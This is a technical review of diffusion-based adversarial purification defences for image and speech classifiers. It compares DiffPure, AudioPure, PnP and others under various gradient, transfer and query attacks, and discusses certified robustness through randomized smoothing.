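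PurSAMERE's 67.9% is not comparable with the other purifiers' results. Hoang and colleagues attacked PurSAMERE with BPDA, using the identity function in the backward pass. They compare the result with 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM, which they also describe as BPDA results, but both figures come from Li and colleagues' full-gradient attack. DiffPure scored 81% under BPDA, which would make it look more robust than PurSAMERE, although Hoang and colleagues' attacker had the advantage of knowing the noise.

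Using ten times as many attack steps barely changed PurSAMERE's accuracy, but more steps cannot correct a poor gradient. An exact attack would have to differentiate through the search, which requires second derivatives because each update already uses the gradient of R. The same is true of Defense-GAN's latent search. This would be slow over 232 updates, but checkpointing could limit memory use, and an attacker could also try a shorter search as a surrogate.

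Nguyen and colleagues designed NADD to tolerate more noise than DiffPure. To keep the picture recognisable, the reverse process pulls the image towards a target at a random distance from the input:

x̄ = x + r · v/‖v‖, with r between κ_min and κ_max

where v points in a random direction. The outer limit is meant to preserve the content, and the inner limit is meant to stop the purifier from reproducing the perturbation. But x is the image as received, so the target for an attacked image contains the perturbation too. NADD therefore switches off the correction before the last steps.

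Nguyen and colleagues prove that the image can be kept inside the outer limit with high probability, but their guarantee for the inner limit is very weak. With N diffusion steps, it gives a probability of at least 1/(2√(2π) N), which is about 0.5% for the 38 steps in their main configuration. The inner limit must also be very small. The proof therefore gives little assurance that the purifier avoids reproducing a perturbation.

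With a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, NADD reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record. Because NADD takes so few steps, they can compute full gradients, an improvement on many earlier tests. But Lee and Kim found AutoAttack clearly weaker than PGD with EOT against the randomized purifiers they tested, and NADD adds even more noise than those did.

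NADD is also fast, taking 1.08 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card. That is about four times as fast as DiffPure, the purifier it most resembles, which takes 4.13 seconds. The advertised 47-fold speed-up is relative to a later purifier by Lee and Kim that runs the diffusion model eight times.

### Attacking one purifier through another

An attacker may not need access to the purifier that protects the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests perturbations made against one purifier on eight others. The attack, PGDTransfer, is ordinary PGD with 40 steps and five random draws per step. It computes gradients through an unprotected ResNet-50 classifier and a substitute diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. The classifier stays the same when the purifier changes, so the attacker still has full knowledge of the downstream model.

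The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on ImageNet-type photographs at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The BPDA attack uses the same substitute purifier in the forward pass but replaces it with the identity function in the backward pass. SSNI, a method from Sun and colleagues, chooses the noise level for each input, and MimicDiffusion is a guided purifier.

| Purifier protecting the target | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | PGDTransfer |
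|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

The oblivious attack in the first column hardly affects DiffPure, which misclassifies 4.8% of these images even without an attack. Gradients through the substitute raise the success rate to 63.6%, four times the rate with BPDA. BPDA works much better against the mean filter and JPEG compression, which the identity function approximates more closely.

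SSNI does worse than DiffPure under both adaptive attacks. It also has the highest clean accuracy of the eight purifiers, at 97.8%, which would fit a method that often adds less noise. Choosing the noise level for each image may therefore have preserved accuracy on clean images while lowering it on attacked ones. Sun and colleagues had found that SSNI improved robustness when they tested it with BPDA.

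Perturbations made through simpler substitutes (a mean filter or a noise-and-blur purifier) succeeded against DiffPure less than 8% of the time. To find out why a diffusion substitute works better, the same study randomly changed an image's pixels, purified the results and recorded where the output varied. Every pair of purifiers shared some sensitive areas, and the stronger purifiers had fewer sensitive areas. A perturbation that survives a strong purifier has to use those few areas, which tend to be sensitive in other purifiers too.

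The study also independently compared the specialised attacks. Against DiffPure, DiffAttack succeeded 60.0% of the time, Kassis and colleagues' DiffBreak 53.0% and Wang and colleagues' DiffHammer 47.2%, all less often than PGDTransfer. DiffBreak worked under a perceptual limit instead of the L-infinity budget, so its figure is only roughly comparable. An attack with the same kind of gradient as PGDTransfer but no averaging succeeded 49.0% of the time, so averaging even five draws made a considerable difference. PGDTransfer took 2.3 minutes per image.

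### What remains, compared with adversarial training

Most diffusion purifiers kept some robustness under the stronger attacks. Li and colleagues compared several with adversarially trained classifiers, using WRN-70-16 throughout. The table gives percent accuracy under separate attack budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 12 in L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and 1 in L2. The adversarially trained model in the table dates from 2023 and was the best of the four they tested under L-infinity.

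| Defence | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| GDMP | 93.16 | 22.07 | 28.71 | 35.74 |
| ADP | 87.93 | 37.65 | 36.87 | 57.81 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

The undefended classifier misclassifies every attacked image, so DiffPure's 42% accuracy is a real gain against this attack. GDMP and ADP also scored within about four points of Lee and Kim's figures, even though the two groups used different gradient methods and probably different classifiers.

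Under L-infinity, however, adversarial training beats DiffPure by 28 points and ADBM by 23, with slightly better clean accuracy. The 71% that Nie and colleagues first reported for DiffPure would have matched the adversarially trained model. The true gaps may be wider, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness, and the bound is probably looser for purifiers. An adversarially trained classifier without a purifier is deterministic and easy to differentiate, so AutoAttack should come closer to its true robustness.

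The purifiers do far better under L1 and L2. The adversarially trained model, which was trained only on L-infinity perturbations, keeps 8% accuracy under L1, while DiffPure keeps 44%. This supports the argument that a purifier trained on clean data depends less on the type of attack. This comparison is also the least favourable to adversarial training, since a defender who expected L1 or L2 attacks could include them in training.

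Purifiers also look strong against black-box attacks. On photographs of house numbers, with WRN-28-10, DiffPure averaged 92% over three query attacks and one transfer attack, compared with 81% for the best adversarially trained model. But Li and colleagues made the transfer perturbations on the undefended classifier, so that attack did not account for the purifier. PGDTransfer's results suggest that an attacker who made the perturbations on another diffusion purifier would succeed much more often.

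Nguyen and colleagues claim that NADD's 44.23% on ImageNet is a record for adversarial training as well as purification, but this is unlikely to hold for larger classifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B withstood white-box PGD on 86% of the images at the same budget. The attack ran for only ten steps, and the test counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, but these differences probably don't account for the whole gap. The white-box attack succeeded 32% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. PGDTransfer, which doesn't use DiffPure's gradients, succeeded twice as often against DiffPure with an ordinary ResNet-50.

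## What the added noise and the learned denoiser each contribute

Denoising accounts for nearly all of a diffusion purifier's computing time and nearly all of the difficulty in computing attack gradients. If the added noise alone protected the system, a few lines of code could replace the diffusion model. Bai and colleagues tested this for speaker verification by running AudioPure with its denoiser switched off.

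### Leaving out the denoiser

In one test, AudioPure purified the input to ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-verification network, which scored 4,000 pairs of recordings taken from YouTube videos. The attack ran 50 steps of MI-FGSM against the network alone, so it was oblivious to the purifier. Without a purifier, the equal error rate was 1.25% on clean recordings and 69.35% under attack. The table gives error rates in percent for the complete purifier and for its forward noising alone.

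| Purification steps | Complete, clean | Complete, attacked | Noise only, clean | Noise only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 5.70 | 5.95 |

With one or two steps, leaving out the denoiser changes the error by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is less than the variation between runs, since the same attack on the complete two-step purifier gave 4.70% in the main test and 5.10% in a supplementary one. Turning the recording down by √ᾱₙ without adding noise left the error unchanged at 69.35%, so the noise accounts for practically all of the protection in this test. Using noise alone is also much faster. Noising and verification together take 0.7% of the recording's duration, compared with 7.8% for the complete purifier with one step and 21.2% with three.

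The denoiser looks even less useful on clean recordings. The error was slightly higher with it than without it at every step count, even though it should at least restore the voice after the noise has covered it. The choice of model probably contributed. Bai and colleagues used the published AudioPure model, which was trained on one-second spoken digits, on much longer and more varied speech. A denoiser trained on speech similar to these recordings might do better.

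A comparison with plain noise points the same way. With one purification step, AudioPure adds noise with a standard deviation of √β₁ = 0.01. Bai and colleagues also tested a baseline that adds Gaussian noise of exactly that size and does nothing else. The two purifiers scored almost alike:

| | AudioPure, one step | Plain noise, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, clean (%) | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| Equal error rate, 50 steps of MI-FGSM (%) | 3.85 | 3.80 |
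| Impostors accepted under FAKEBOB (%) | 2.87 | 3.13 |
| Speech-to-distortion ratio (dB) | 12.49 | 12.42 |
| Whisper's word error rate (%) | 8.64 | 8.49 |

The last two rows describe attacked recordings after purification. The speech-to-distortion ratio rose by 0.07 dB. It should have risen by about 6 dB if the denoiser had removed half of the noise's amplitude.

AudioPure's equations suggest another reason. The last step of the usual reverse process adds no fresh noise, but Wu and colleagues define the variance of the fresh noise at step 1 as β₁ instead of zero. A solver that follows their equations literally would subtract the estimated noise and then add new noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, as much as the purifier added at the start. This would explain the poor sound quality after one step, but not the results for three steps, where the purifier starts with noise of 0.024 and should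 end with much less. The unsuitable training data probably matters too.

### Noise with a learned part

Bai and colleagues concluded that the noise was worth improving and the denoiser was optional. Their own purifier, the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP), keeps the forward step but replaces part of the random noise with the output of a network u:

noise(x) = λ · u(x)/‖u(x)‖ + √(1 − λ²) · ε

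x̂ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · noise(x)

Here ε is Gaussian noise and λ, set to 0.7, controls the mixture. "Positive-incentive" noise is noise that reduces uncertainty about the task's outcome, whereas ordinary noise increases it or leaves it unchanged. PnP's schedule starts at the same β₁ as DiffWave's, so the one-step version works at the same noise level as the two purifiers above.

The code probably doesn't compute the formula as printed. Dividing u(x) by its L2 norm gives the learned part a norm of 1, while one second of Gaussian noise has a norm of about √16,000, or 126. The learned part would then be too faint to matter, and PnP's output should be about 2.9 dB cleaner than with plain noise, because the Gaussian part is only 0.71 times as strong. The measured difference is 0.7 dB, which suggests that the code makes the learned part roughly as loud as the random part.

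To train u, Bai and colleagues generated attacks on ECAPA-TDNN with 50 steps of PGD and kept that network's weights fixed. For a clean recording x and its attacked version, with purified outputs x̂ and x̂′, the loss is

max(0, m − s(x, x̂)) + max(0, m − s(x, x̂′)) + γ · (energy of the learned noise)

where s is the speaker-similarity score and m is 0.9. The loss is low when both outputs still sound like the original speaker to the verification network.

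The term u(x) is a fixed function of the input, so calling it noise is a little misleading. If the network learned to output the negative of the perturbation, it would be a denoiser. PnP is in effect a learned correction plus some random noise. It is also trained on stored attacks against the undefended model, the same method that left Joshi and colleagues' first speech denoiser vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

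Against oblivious attacks, PnP does about as well as plain noise. Averaged over three lengths of MI-FGSM, the error was 3.58% with one-step PnP and 3.63% with plain noise. PnP did better on clean recordings, with an error of 1.75% compared with 2.95% for plain noise. It also protected three other verification networks without retraining, with errors under attack between 0.70% and 2.90%. Purification and verification with PnP took 1.4% of the recording's duration, compared with 5.0% for one-step AudioPure on the same graphics card.

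PnP purification lowers sound quality. The attacked recordings scored 3.78 on PESQ before purification and 1.61 after one-step PnP, which is better than plain noise (1.44) but still poor. Two-step PnP scored 1.17. In a variant called PnP-Gaussian, which adds the learned noise at full strength without the diffusion schedule, the distortion was louder than the speech and Whisper got 23.7% of the words wrong.

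Bai and colleagues repaired most of this damage by training a new DiffWave model on VoxCeleb speech to remove PnP's own noise, which raised PESQ to 3.59. So a diffusion denoiser can clean these recordings when its training matches them. But removing more of the noise also slightly reduced protection, with the error under oblivious attack rising from 4.45% to 5.45%.

### When the attacker accounts for the purifier

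Bai and colleagues then repeated the 50-step MI-FGSM attack, computing gradients through the whole defended system. The table compares error rates under the two attacks. The last column gives the error when they removed the purifier and fed the recordings from this adaptive attack to the network alone.

| Purifier | Oblivious | Adaptive | Adaptive recordings, purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, one step | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
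| Plain noise, 0.01 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 |
| PnP, one step | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP, two steps | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 |
| PnP, one step, with AudioPure's denoiser | 4.35 | 11.95 | 14.60 |
| PnP, one step, with its own denoiser | 5.45 | 20.60 | 5.10 |

AudioPure and plain noise, which were almost indistinguishable before, now differ by a factor of four. This is the only result in the study that clearly favours AudioPure, and it has two possible explanations. The denoiser may make the system more robust by removing perturbations that survive the noise. Or it may only make the attacker's gradients worse, in which case perturbations that defeat AudioPure exist and the attack missed them.

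A defense that only adds noise is very easy to attack, because any change to the input changes the output by the same amount. The attacker can therefore use the verification network's gradient at the noisy recording without correction. With AudioPure, the gradient must also pass through the noise-estimating network, whose response may change sharply with the noise.

The close match in the earlier tests makes weak gradients a serious possibility. A denoiser that barely changes sound quality, clean accuracy or oblivious robustness is unlikely to have removed three-quarters of the errors that an adaptive attack can cause. The denoiser trained for PnP is further evidence that denoising itself does not protect the model. It cleans the recording far better than AudioPure's denoiser does, but adding it to PnP raised the error under adaptive attack from 11.15% to 20.60%.

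A purifier with one reverse step should be easy to differentiate through, because the attacker needs only one extra pass through a network. In tests on images, Kang and colleagues found that purifiers with short diffusion lengths were vulnerable, and they attributed this to easier gradient computation. If the attack on AudioPure did fail, randomness and a rough loss surface are more likely causes than the length of the computation.

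Playing the recordings made against plain noise to the system with AudioPure would largely settle the matter. One-step AudioPure begins by adding the same kind of noise, so an attacker who left the denoiser out of the calculation would get these same recordings. If the error stayed near 10%, the denoiser would be removing perturbations that plain noise lets through. If it rose to around 40%, the adaptive attack on AudioPure would have missed most of the errors it could have caused. The replay and the adaptive attack use the same perturbation budget, so the higher of their two error rates would be the better estimate of AudioPure's weakness. Bai and colleagues report replaying their recordings only on the bare network, not on another purifier.

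The replay would have to handle randomness carefully, because the original test may not have done so. Bai and colleagues do not mention EOT, so the attack probably used a single noise draw at each step. MI-FGSM partly makes up for this because, with the momentum setting they used, each update adds the new gradient to the sum of all earlier ones, which averages out some of the noise over 50 steps. Averaging several draws within each step can still make an attack much stronger. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports that using ten draws per step instead of one lowered the accuracy of DiffPure on small photographs from 69% to 56%, and that of three other diffusion purifiers by about 12 or 13 points each. AudioPure's adaptive error could well be higher than 10.40% for this reason alone.

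It is also unclear whether the test drew fresh noise when it scored the finished recordings. Oddly, the plain-noise recordings caused a 41.60% error with noise but only 2.40% without it, hardly more than clean speech. A perturbation that works under many different noise patterns would normally do some harm without noise, while one fitted to a single stored pattern might not. If the plain-noise test reused its noise, the 41.60% would be the error caused by an attacker who knew the noise in advance, and the comparison with AudioPure would be fair only if that attacker knew AudioPure's noise too. The bare network's results can't prove this, since the oblivious perturbations show the opposite pattern, working without noise and hardly at all with it. Scoring every recording under several fresh draws of noise would settle the question.

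### Giving the attacker the noise

Fixing the noise and revealing it to the attacker isolates what the denoiser and the classifier contribute. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* applies this test to DiffPure-style image purifiers, which use 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps. It attacks 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

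| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Forward noise only | 45.41 |
| Reverse noise only | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

An attacker who knows only the forward noise gains little, because the reverse process still adds fresh noise at each step. If the attacker knows the reverse noise too, accuracy falls by nearly two-thirds. A second purifier used DDIM, a sampler whose reverse process adds no noise, so its only randomness was the forward noise. Its accuracy was 42.19% under the ordinary attack and, in a table by Hoang and colleagues, 4.98% when the attacker knew that noise. The undefended classifier scored 0%. The denoiser therefore removed very little of a perturbation designed for one particular noise pattern.

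This agrees with the audio result that the noise matters more, but on images the denoiser also makes it possible to use a lot of noise, even if it does little against the perturbation itself. After 100 steps of the standard schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an ordinary classifier would probably fail on such images without a denoiser. One-step AudioPure doesn't need the denoiser for this purpose, because noise of 0.01 leaves speech clear enough for a verification network to work almost normally.

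The test does not rule out real protection from randomness, and a smaller experiment in the same study suggests there is some. An attacker who had to find a single perturbation for 128 known noise patterns raised the loss much less than one who targeted a single known pattern. No perturbation seemed to work well on all the patterns, though the experiment used only one gradient step on 128 images, and a longer search might find one that works better across them.

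Training can make the denoiser contribute more. The study's method, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), computes perturbations that make a classifier fail after denoising, reshapes them to resemble Gaussian noise, and trains the diffusion model to remove them. With DDIM, ADDT raised accuracy from 4.98% to 39.16% against an attacker who knew the noise, according to figures that Hoang and colleagues list. Under the ordinary attack, accuracy rose only from 42.19% to 46.48%. With the sampler that also adds noise during the reverse process, ADDT barely changed accuracy against the attacker who knew the noise (16.80% to 17.09%). Purifiers with similar accuracy under the ordinary attack can therefore differ greatly in how much their denoisers contribute.

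Wu and colleagues do not report such a test for AudioPure. It would be easy to run because a three-step purifier uses only a few noise draws per recording, so the tester could store the draws from one run and reuse them in both the attack and the scoring.

### What smoothing can prove

All the results so far depend on how well somebody attacked the system. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by turning the added noise into a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many noisy copies of a recording, x + σε, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives the right answer on a share p of the copies. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by ‖δ‖, but it still overlaps the old cloud. The share of right answers cannot fall below

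Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. This stays above one half, so the vote cannot change, as long as

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, a recording has a certified radius of 0.25 if the classifier is right on 69% of its noisy copies. The guarantee does not depend on gradients, and it covers every perturbation within that L2 distance, whatever method the attacker uses. It holds for any classifier, including one with a diffusion model in front of it.

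The classifier has to recognise very noisy recordings, which is difficult, but a diffusion model can help by denoising each copy first. Wu and colleagues find the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ and scale the noisy copy by √ᾱₙ to match the network's input scale at that step. They then estimate the clean signal with a single application of the formula that the surrogate attack uses for its large steps.

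A single pass keeps the computation manageable, since each recording requires classifying 100,000 noisy copies. For σ = 0.5, the table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of spoken digits for which the voted answer is right and provably stays right within each radius.

| System | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on noisy recordings | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
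| AudioPure's diffusion model and an ordinary classifier | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |

With the same noise and the same kind of classifier, the denoiser raises certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 21% to 40% by making noisy speech recognisable. Training the classifier on noisy recordings achieves nearly the same at that radius (39%), but the denoiser helps more at larger radii and doesn't require retraining the classifier. With σ = 1, where the speech is even harder to recognise, the denoiser was ahead at every radius, though certified accuracy at 0.25 was only 22%.

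The noise level in these tests is slightly ambiguous. Smoothing normally treats σ as a standard deviation, but Wu and colleagues' appendix defines the noisy recording as x + √σ · z, which makes σ a variance. They also choose the diffusion step so that (1 − ᾱₙ)/ᾱₙ equals σ, whereas a standard deviation would require σ². The two readings are equivalent for σ = 1. For σ = 0.5, the noise would have a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 0.71, and the matching step in DiffWave's schedule would be about 66 or 89. If the code added noise of 0.71 and calculated the radius from 0.5, the published radii would be too small, and the 40% would hold up to a radius of about 0.35. The radii would be too large only if the code added noise of 0.5 and calculated the radius from 0.71, and nothing in the published equations suggests that.

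The 40% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 is not a guaranteed minimum for the purifier that scored 84% in AudioPure's attack tests, although the L2 budget in those tests was nearly the same, at 0.253. The two systems use the same network but differ in almost everything else. The certified system adds noise of at least 0.5, takes one large denoising step and votes over 100,000 copies, while the deployed purifier adds noise of 0.024, takes three small steps and makes one prediction. Without an attack, the certified system recognises only 45% of the digits, compared with 97% for the deployed one.

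Voting matters as much as the noise level. When an attack moves a recording close to the edge of its certified radius, the classifier may be right on barely more than half of the noisy copies. The vote is still correct, but a purifier that classifies one copy would be wrong almost half the time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* makes the same distinction for images. Averaging over many noise draws can smooth the loss surface, but a purifier that runs once uses a single draw, whose loss surface may still be steep.

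A defender could add voting to the three-step purifier, but the purifier's noise is too faint to certify the full budget. Certifying a radius of 0.253 with noise of 0.0245 would require Φ⁻¹(p) to exceed 10. The system would have to misclassify fewer than one in 10²⁴ noisy copies, which no practical number of samples can establish. Even if it classified 100,000 noisy copies without an error, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.09, just over a third of the budget.

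## Audio diffusion purifiers under full-gradient attack

AudioPure's three-step purifier has no certified robustness at the full attack budget, so the evidence for its robustness depends on how strong Wu and colleagues' attacks were. They ran PGD on spoken digits, using the adjoint method to compute gradients through the purifier, with perturbations of up to 0.002 in L-infinity or 0.253 in L2. The main test used up to 100 steps, a separate test went to 150, and another varied the number of noise draws. The table gives robust accuracy in percent by number of PGD steps.

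| System | Norm | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | L-infinity | 86 | 79 | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| AudioPure | L-infinity | 89 | 89 | 89 | 85 | 84 |
| Adversarial training | L2 | 73 | 70 | 68 | 65 | 65 |
| AudioPure | L2 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 85 | 84 |

The abstract claims a gain of up to 20 points over adversarial training. That figure fits the L2 comparison after 100 steps (84% against 65%), where the adversarially trained classifier had trained only on L-infinity attacks. Under L-infinity, AudioPure leads by three points after ten steps and by 13 after 100. The gap widens because the adversarially trained classifier loses 15 points over the extra steps, while AudioPure loses five. Either AudioPure has few weaknesses left for the attack to find after ten steps, or its gradients don't help the attack find them.

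The attack clearly works when gradients are easy to compute. Wu and colleagues also tested five simple front ends that smooth, downsample or filter the waveform. After 100 attack steps, accuracy was 1% or less with each of them, the same as with no defence. A classifier trained with a penalty on its own input gradients kept 18% accuracy after 70 steps at its best setting. But attacking these defences doesn't require the adjoint method, so these results don't test the part of the attack that is in doubt.

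Of the two main defences, adversarial training does better than AudioPure against attacks that don't use gradients. Wu and colleagues ran the query attack FAKEBOB for 200 steps with 200 altered copies per step, or 40,000 queries per clip. Adversarial training kept 92% accuracy and AudioPure 86%. AudioPure therefore leads only under attacks that use gradients, and its gradients are much harder to compute than those of the adversarially trained model.

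Wu and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They trained a copy of the classifier on the defended system's output scores, attacked the copy, and fed the perturbed audio to the defended system. Its accuracy was 99% with one purification step and 94% with five, only slightly below the 100% and 96% it scored on clean audio. However, the copy contained no purifier, so the perturbations were not optimized to survive purification. The copy of the five-step system also produced weak attacks, which left even the undefended classifier with 58% accuracy. On images, perturbations made through a substitute purifier transferred far better than those made on a classifier alone. An attacker could use a substitute purifier here too, because DiffWave is public.

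### How many clips

Wu and colleagues do not state how many spoken digits they attacked, but 100 is likely. Every accuracy they report is a whole percentage, their timing test averages over 100 clips, and their second keyword dataset has exactly 100 test clips. Running time also suggests a small sample. At their published speed, a 100-step attack with one noise draw per step would take nearly five minutes per clip, including the adjoint method's second run through the purifier. Attacking 100 clips would take about eight hours, and 4,000 clips nearly two weeks, unless they processed many clips at once.

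With 100 clips, AudioPure's 84% has a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 90%, and adversarial training's 71% has an interval of about 62% to 79%. The 13-point difference is 2.2 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, and the 19-point difference under L2 is more than three, so AudioPure's lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Smaller differences, such as the rise in L2 accuracy from 83% to 85% between 30 and 50 steps, are too small to interpret, because two points would be only two clips and the purifier's output can vary between runs.

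The interval covers only the choice of clips. A weak attack would overstate AudioPure's robustness just as much on 4,000 clips.

### Equal scores from unequal budgets

If both attacks were close to optimal, AudioPure's 84% accuracy under each would mean that the additional perturbations allowed by the L2 budget did not help the attacker.

A first-order estimate suggests that the room should be worth something. If the loss has gradient v over the d samples of a clip, the best L-infinity perturbation raises it by ε‖v‖₁ and the best L2 perturbation by ε√d‖v‖₂. The L2 attacker's advantage is the ratio

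√d ‖v‖₂ / ‖v‖₁

which equals 1 only if the gradient has the same magnitude at every sample. For normally distributed gradients it is about 1.25. If the gradient is also confined to a quarter of the clip, which is plausible for a short word in a one-second recording, the ratio is 2.5. The L2 attacker then has the equivalent of an L-infinity budget between 0.0025 and 0.005.

Other systems in the same study lost accuracy when the attacker switched from L-infinity to L2. After 100 steps, accuracy was six points lower under L2 for the adversarially trained classifier and 22 points lower for the spectrogram purifier DiffSpec. AudioPure with DiffWave had the same accuracy under both attacks.

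An innocent explanation is that AudioPure hardly reacted to larger L-infinity budgets either. With three purification steps, a budget four times as large lowered its accuracy by only four points. An L2 attacker with an advantage of 1.25 to 2.5 might then gain only two or three points, too few to see in 100 clips. But the L-infinity attacks used only ten steps, and either a very robust system or an attack with poor gradients would produce that result.

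The existing recordings could give a tighter estimate of L2 accuracy without a new attack. Every L-infinity perturbation is also allowed under the L2 budget, so a clip should count as broken under L2 if either attack broke it. Each attack broke 16% of the clips, so L2 accuracy would be between 68%, if they broke entirely different clips, and 84%, if they broke the same ones. The tester would have to run both sets of recordings through the purifier again with fresh noise, since a random purifier also fails on some clips by chance.

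### A student re-run

An undated student project page, *Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, reports much lower figures for AudioPure. It compares AudioPure and DualPure with its own purifier, MultiDiff, on 100 spoken digits, with five runs per test. The strongest version of MultiDiff appears to purify each clip from eight random starts and keep the answer with the widest margin. For FAKEBOB, the page reports accuracy with 20 and 200 copies per step.

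| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 10 steps | L-infinity, 100 | L2, 10 steps | L2, 100 | FAKEBOB, 20 | FAKEBOB, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 87.2 | 36.6 |
| AudioPure | 95.2 | 80 | 63 | 59.6 | 29.2 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| DualPure | 95.3 | 84.4 | 74 | 55 | 41.2 | 85.6 | 86 |
| MultiDiff | 97 | 87.6 | 83.2 | 57.6 | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 |

After 100 steps, AudioPure's accuracy was 21 points lower than in the original test under L-infinity and 55 points lower under L2. It fell by about two points between steps 70 and 100 under each norm, whereas Wu and colleagues saw no further drop after step 70. Under L2, AudioPure had the highest accuracy of the three purifiers after ten steps but the lowest after 100, so ten steps were too few to rank them correctly.

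This is weak evidence. The page describes the attacks as adaptive but gives no perturbation budgets, gradient method, number of noise draws or number of purification steps. A larger perturbation budget alone could explain the lower scores. It should also hurt the undefended classifier, so that classifier's accuracy offers a rough check, but the results are mixed. Its accuracy was 0.2% after ten L-infinity steps, compared with 3% in the original test, but 36.6% under FAKEBOB with 200 copies, compared with 21%. The project also has a rival purifier, MultiDiff, to promote, although that gives a tester more reason to test MultiDiff leniently than to attack AudioPure harder.

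The differences between attacks are more informative than the absolute accuracies. Every purifier is far less accurate under L2 attacks than under L-infinity attacks, which is expected if the budgets match those of Wu and colleagues. Gradients also help the attacker much more than in the original test. PGD leaves AudioPure 15 points below its FAKEBOB score, compared with two points originally. Both differences are consistent with an attack that has better gradients, though an L2 budget above 0.253 could also explain the gap between L2 and L-infinity.

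The FAKEBOB columns also suggest that query attacks are a poor test of a randomized purifier. Going from 20 copies per step to 200 lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy by 51 points and AudioPure's by one. (The 200-copy test of AudioPure covered only 53 clips because computing resources were limited.) FAKEBOB estimates its gradient from small differences in score, and the purifier's noise probably hides them by changing the score on every query. Even 200 copies may be too few to average out that noise. With 20 copies, FAKEBOB did more damage to AudioPure than to the undefended classifier. If the attack stopped at its first success, the purifier's randomness would have given it many chances to succeed by luck.

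### Who has tested what

Few other audio diffusion purifiers have been tested against attacks that use gradients through the purifier. In the table, "draws" means the number of noise patterns averaged at each attack step.

| Purifier | Task | Attack through the purifier | Gradient method | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure | Keywords | PGD, both norms | Adjoint | Varied in a separate test |
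| DiffSpec | Keywords | PGD, both norms | Adjoint | Not stated |
| AudioPure, DualPure and MultiDiff, student re-run | Keywords | PGD, both norms | Not stated | Not stated |
| AudioPure, one step | Speaker verification | MI-FGSM, 50 steps | Whole system, method not stated | Not stated |
| PnP with a diffusion denoiser | Speaker verification | MI-FGSM, 50 steps | Whole system, method not stated | Not stated |
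| DGAP | Deepfake detection | PGD, 20 steps | BPDA with the identity | 8 |
| PhonePuRe | Voice cloning | Protective perturbation | BPDA, or adjoint through the first stage | Up to 15 |
| AudioPure with SSNI | Speaker verification | None | – | – |
| DAP | Speaker verification | None | – | – |
| AudioPure on sentences | Transcription | None | – | – |
| WavePurifier | Transcription | None | – | – |

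No test in the table combines exact gradients through every step, a stated number of draws and both norms. Bai and colleagues' speaker-verification test of one-step AudioPure, with its error of 10.40%, may come closest. However, they ran one adaptive attack under one norm, and only on the purifier of each type that did best in their oblivious tests. They therefore did not run it on DAP or on AudioPure with SSNI.

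Sun and colleagues attacked their own method, SSNI, using gradients through a shortened purifier, averaged over 20 random draws, but only on images. They computed the input's noise level once per attack step, outside the averaging loop. The same attack could be applied to a speech purifier almost unchanged. *DualPure* reports its main gain against "white-box" attacks, which may or may not have included the purifier.

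The largest gap in the evidence is for transcription. Kühne and colleagues conclude that two forward diffusion steps "can completely defend against adversarial attacks on sentences", and Guo and colleagues call WavePurifier a universal framework, but neither group tested an attack through the purifier.

### What the image results imply

AudioPure is the same kind of defence as DiffPure and was evaluated with the same adjoint gradients. Much stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 71% to about 46%, and the drop came from their better gradients. Using PGD doesn't make AudioPure's accuracy figure more reliable, because PGD with adjoint gradients left DiffPure at 74%.

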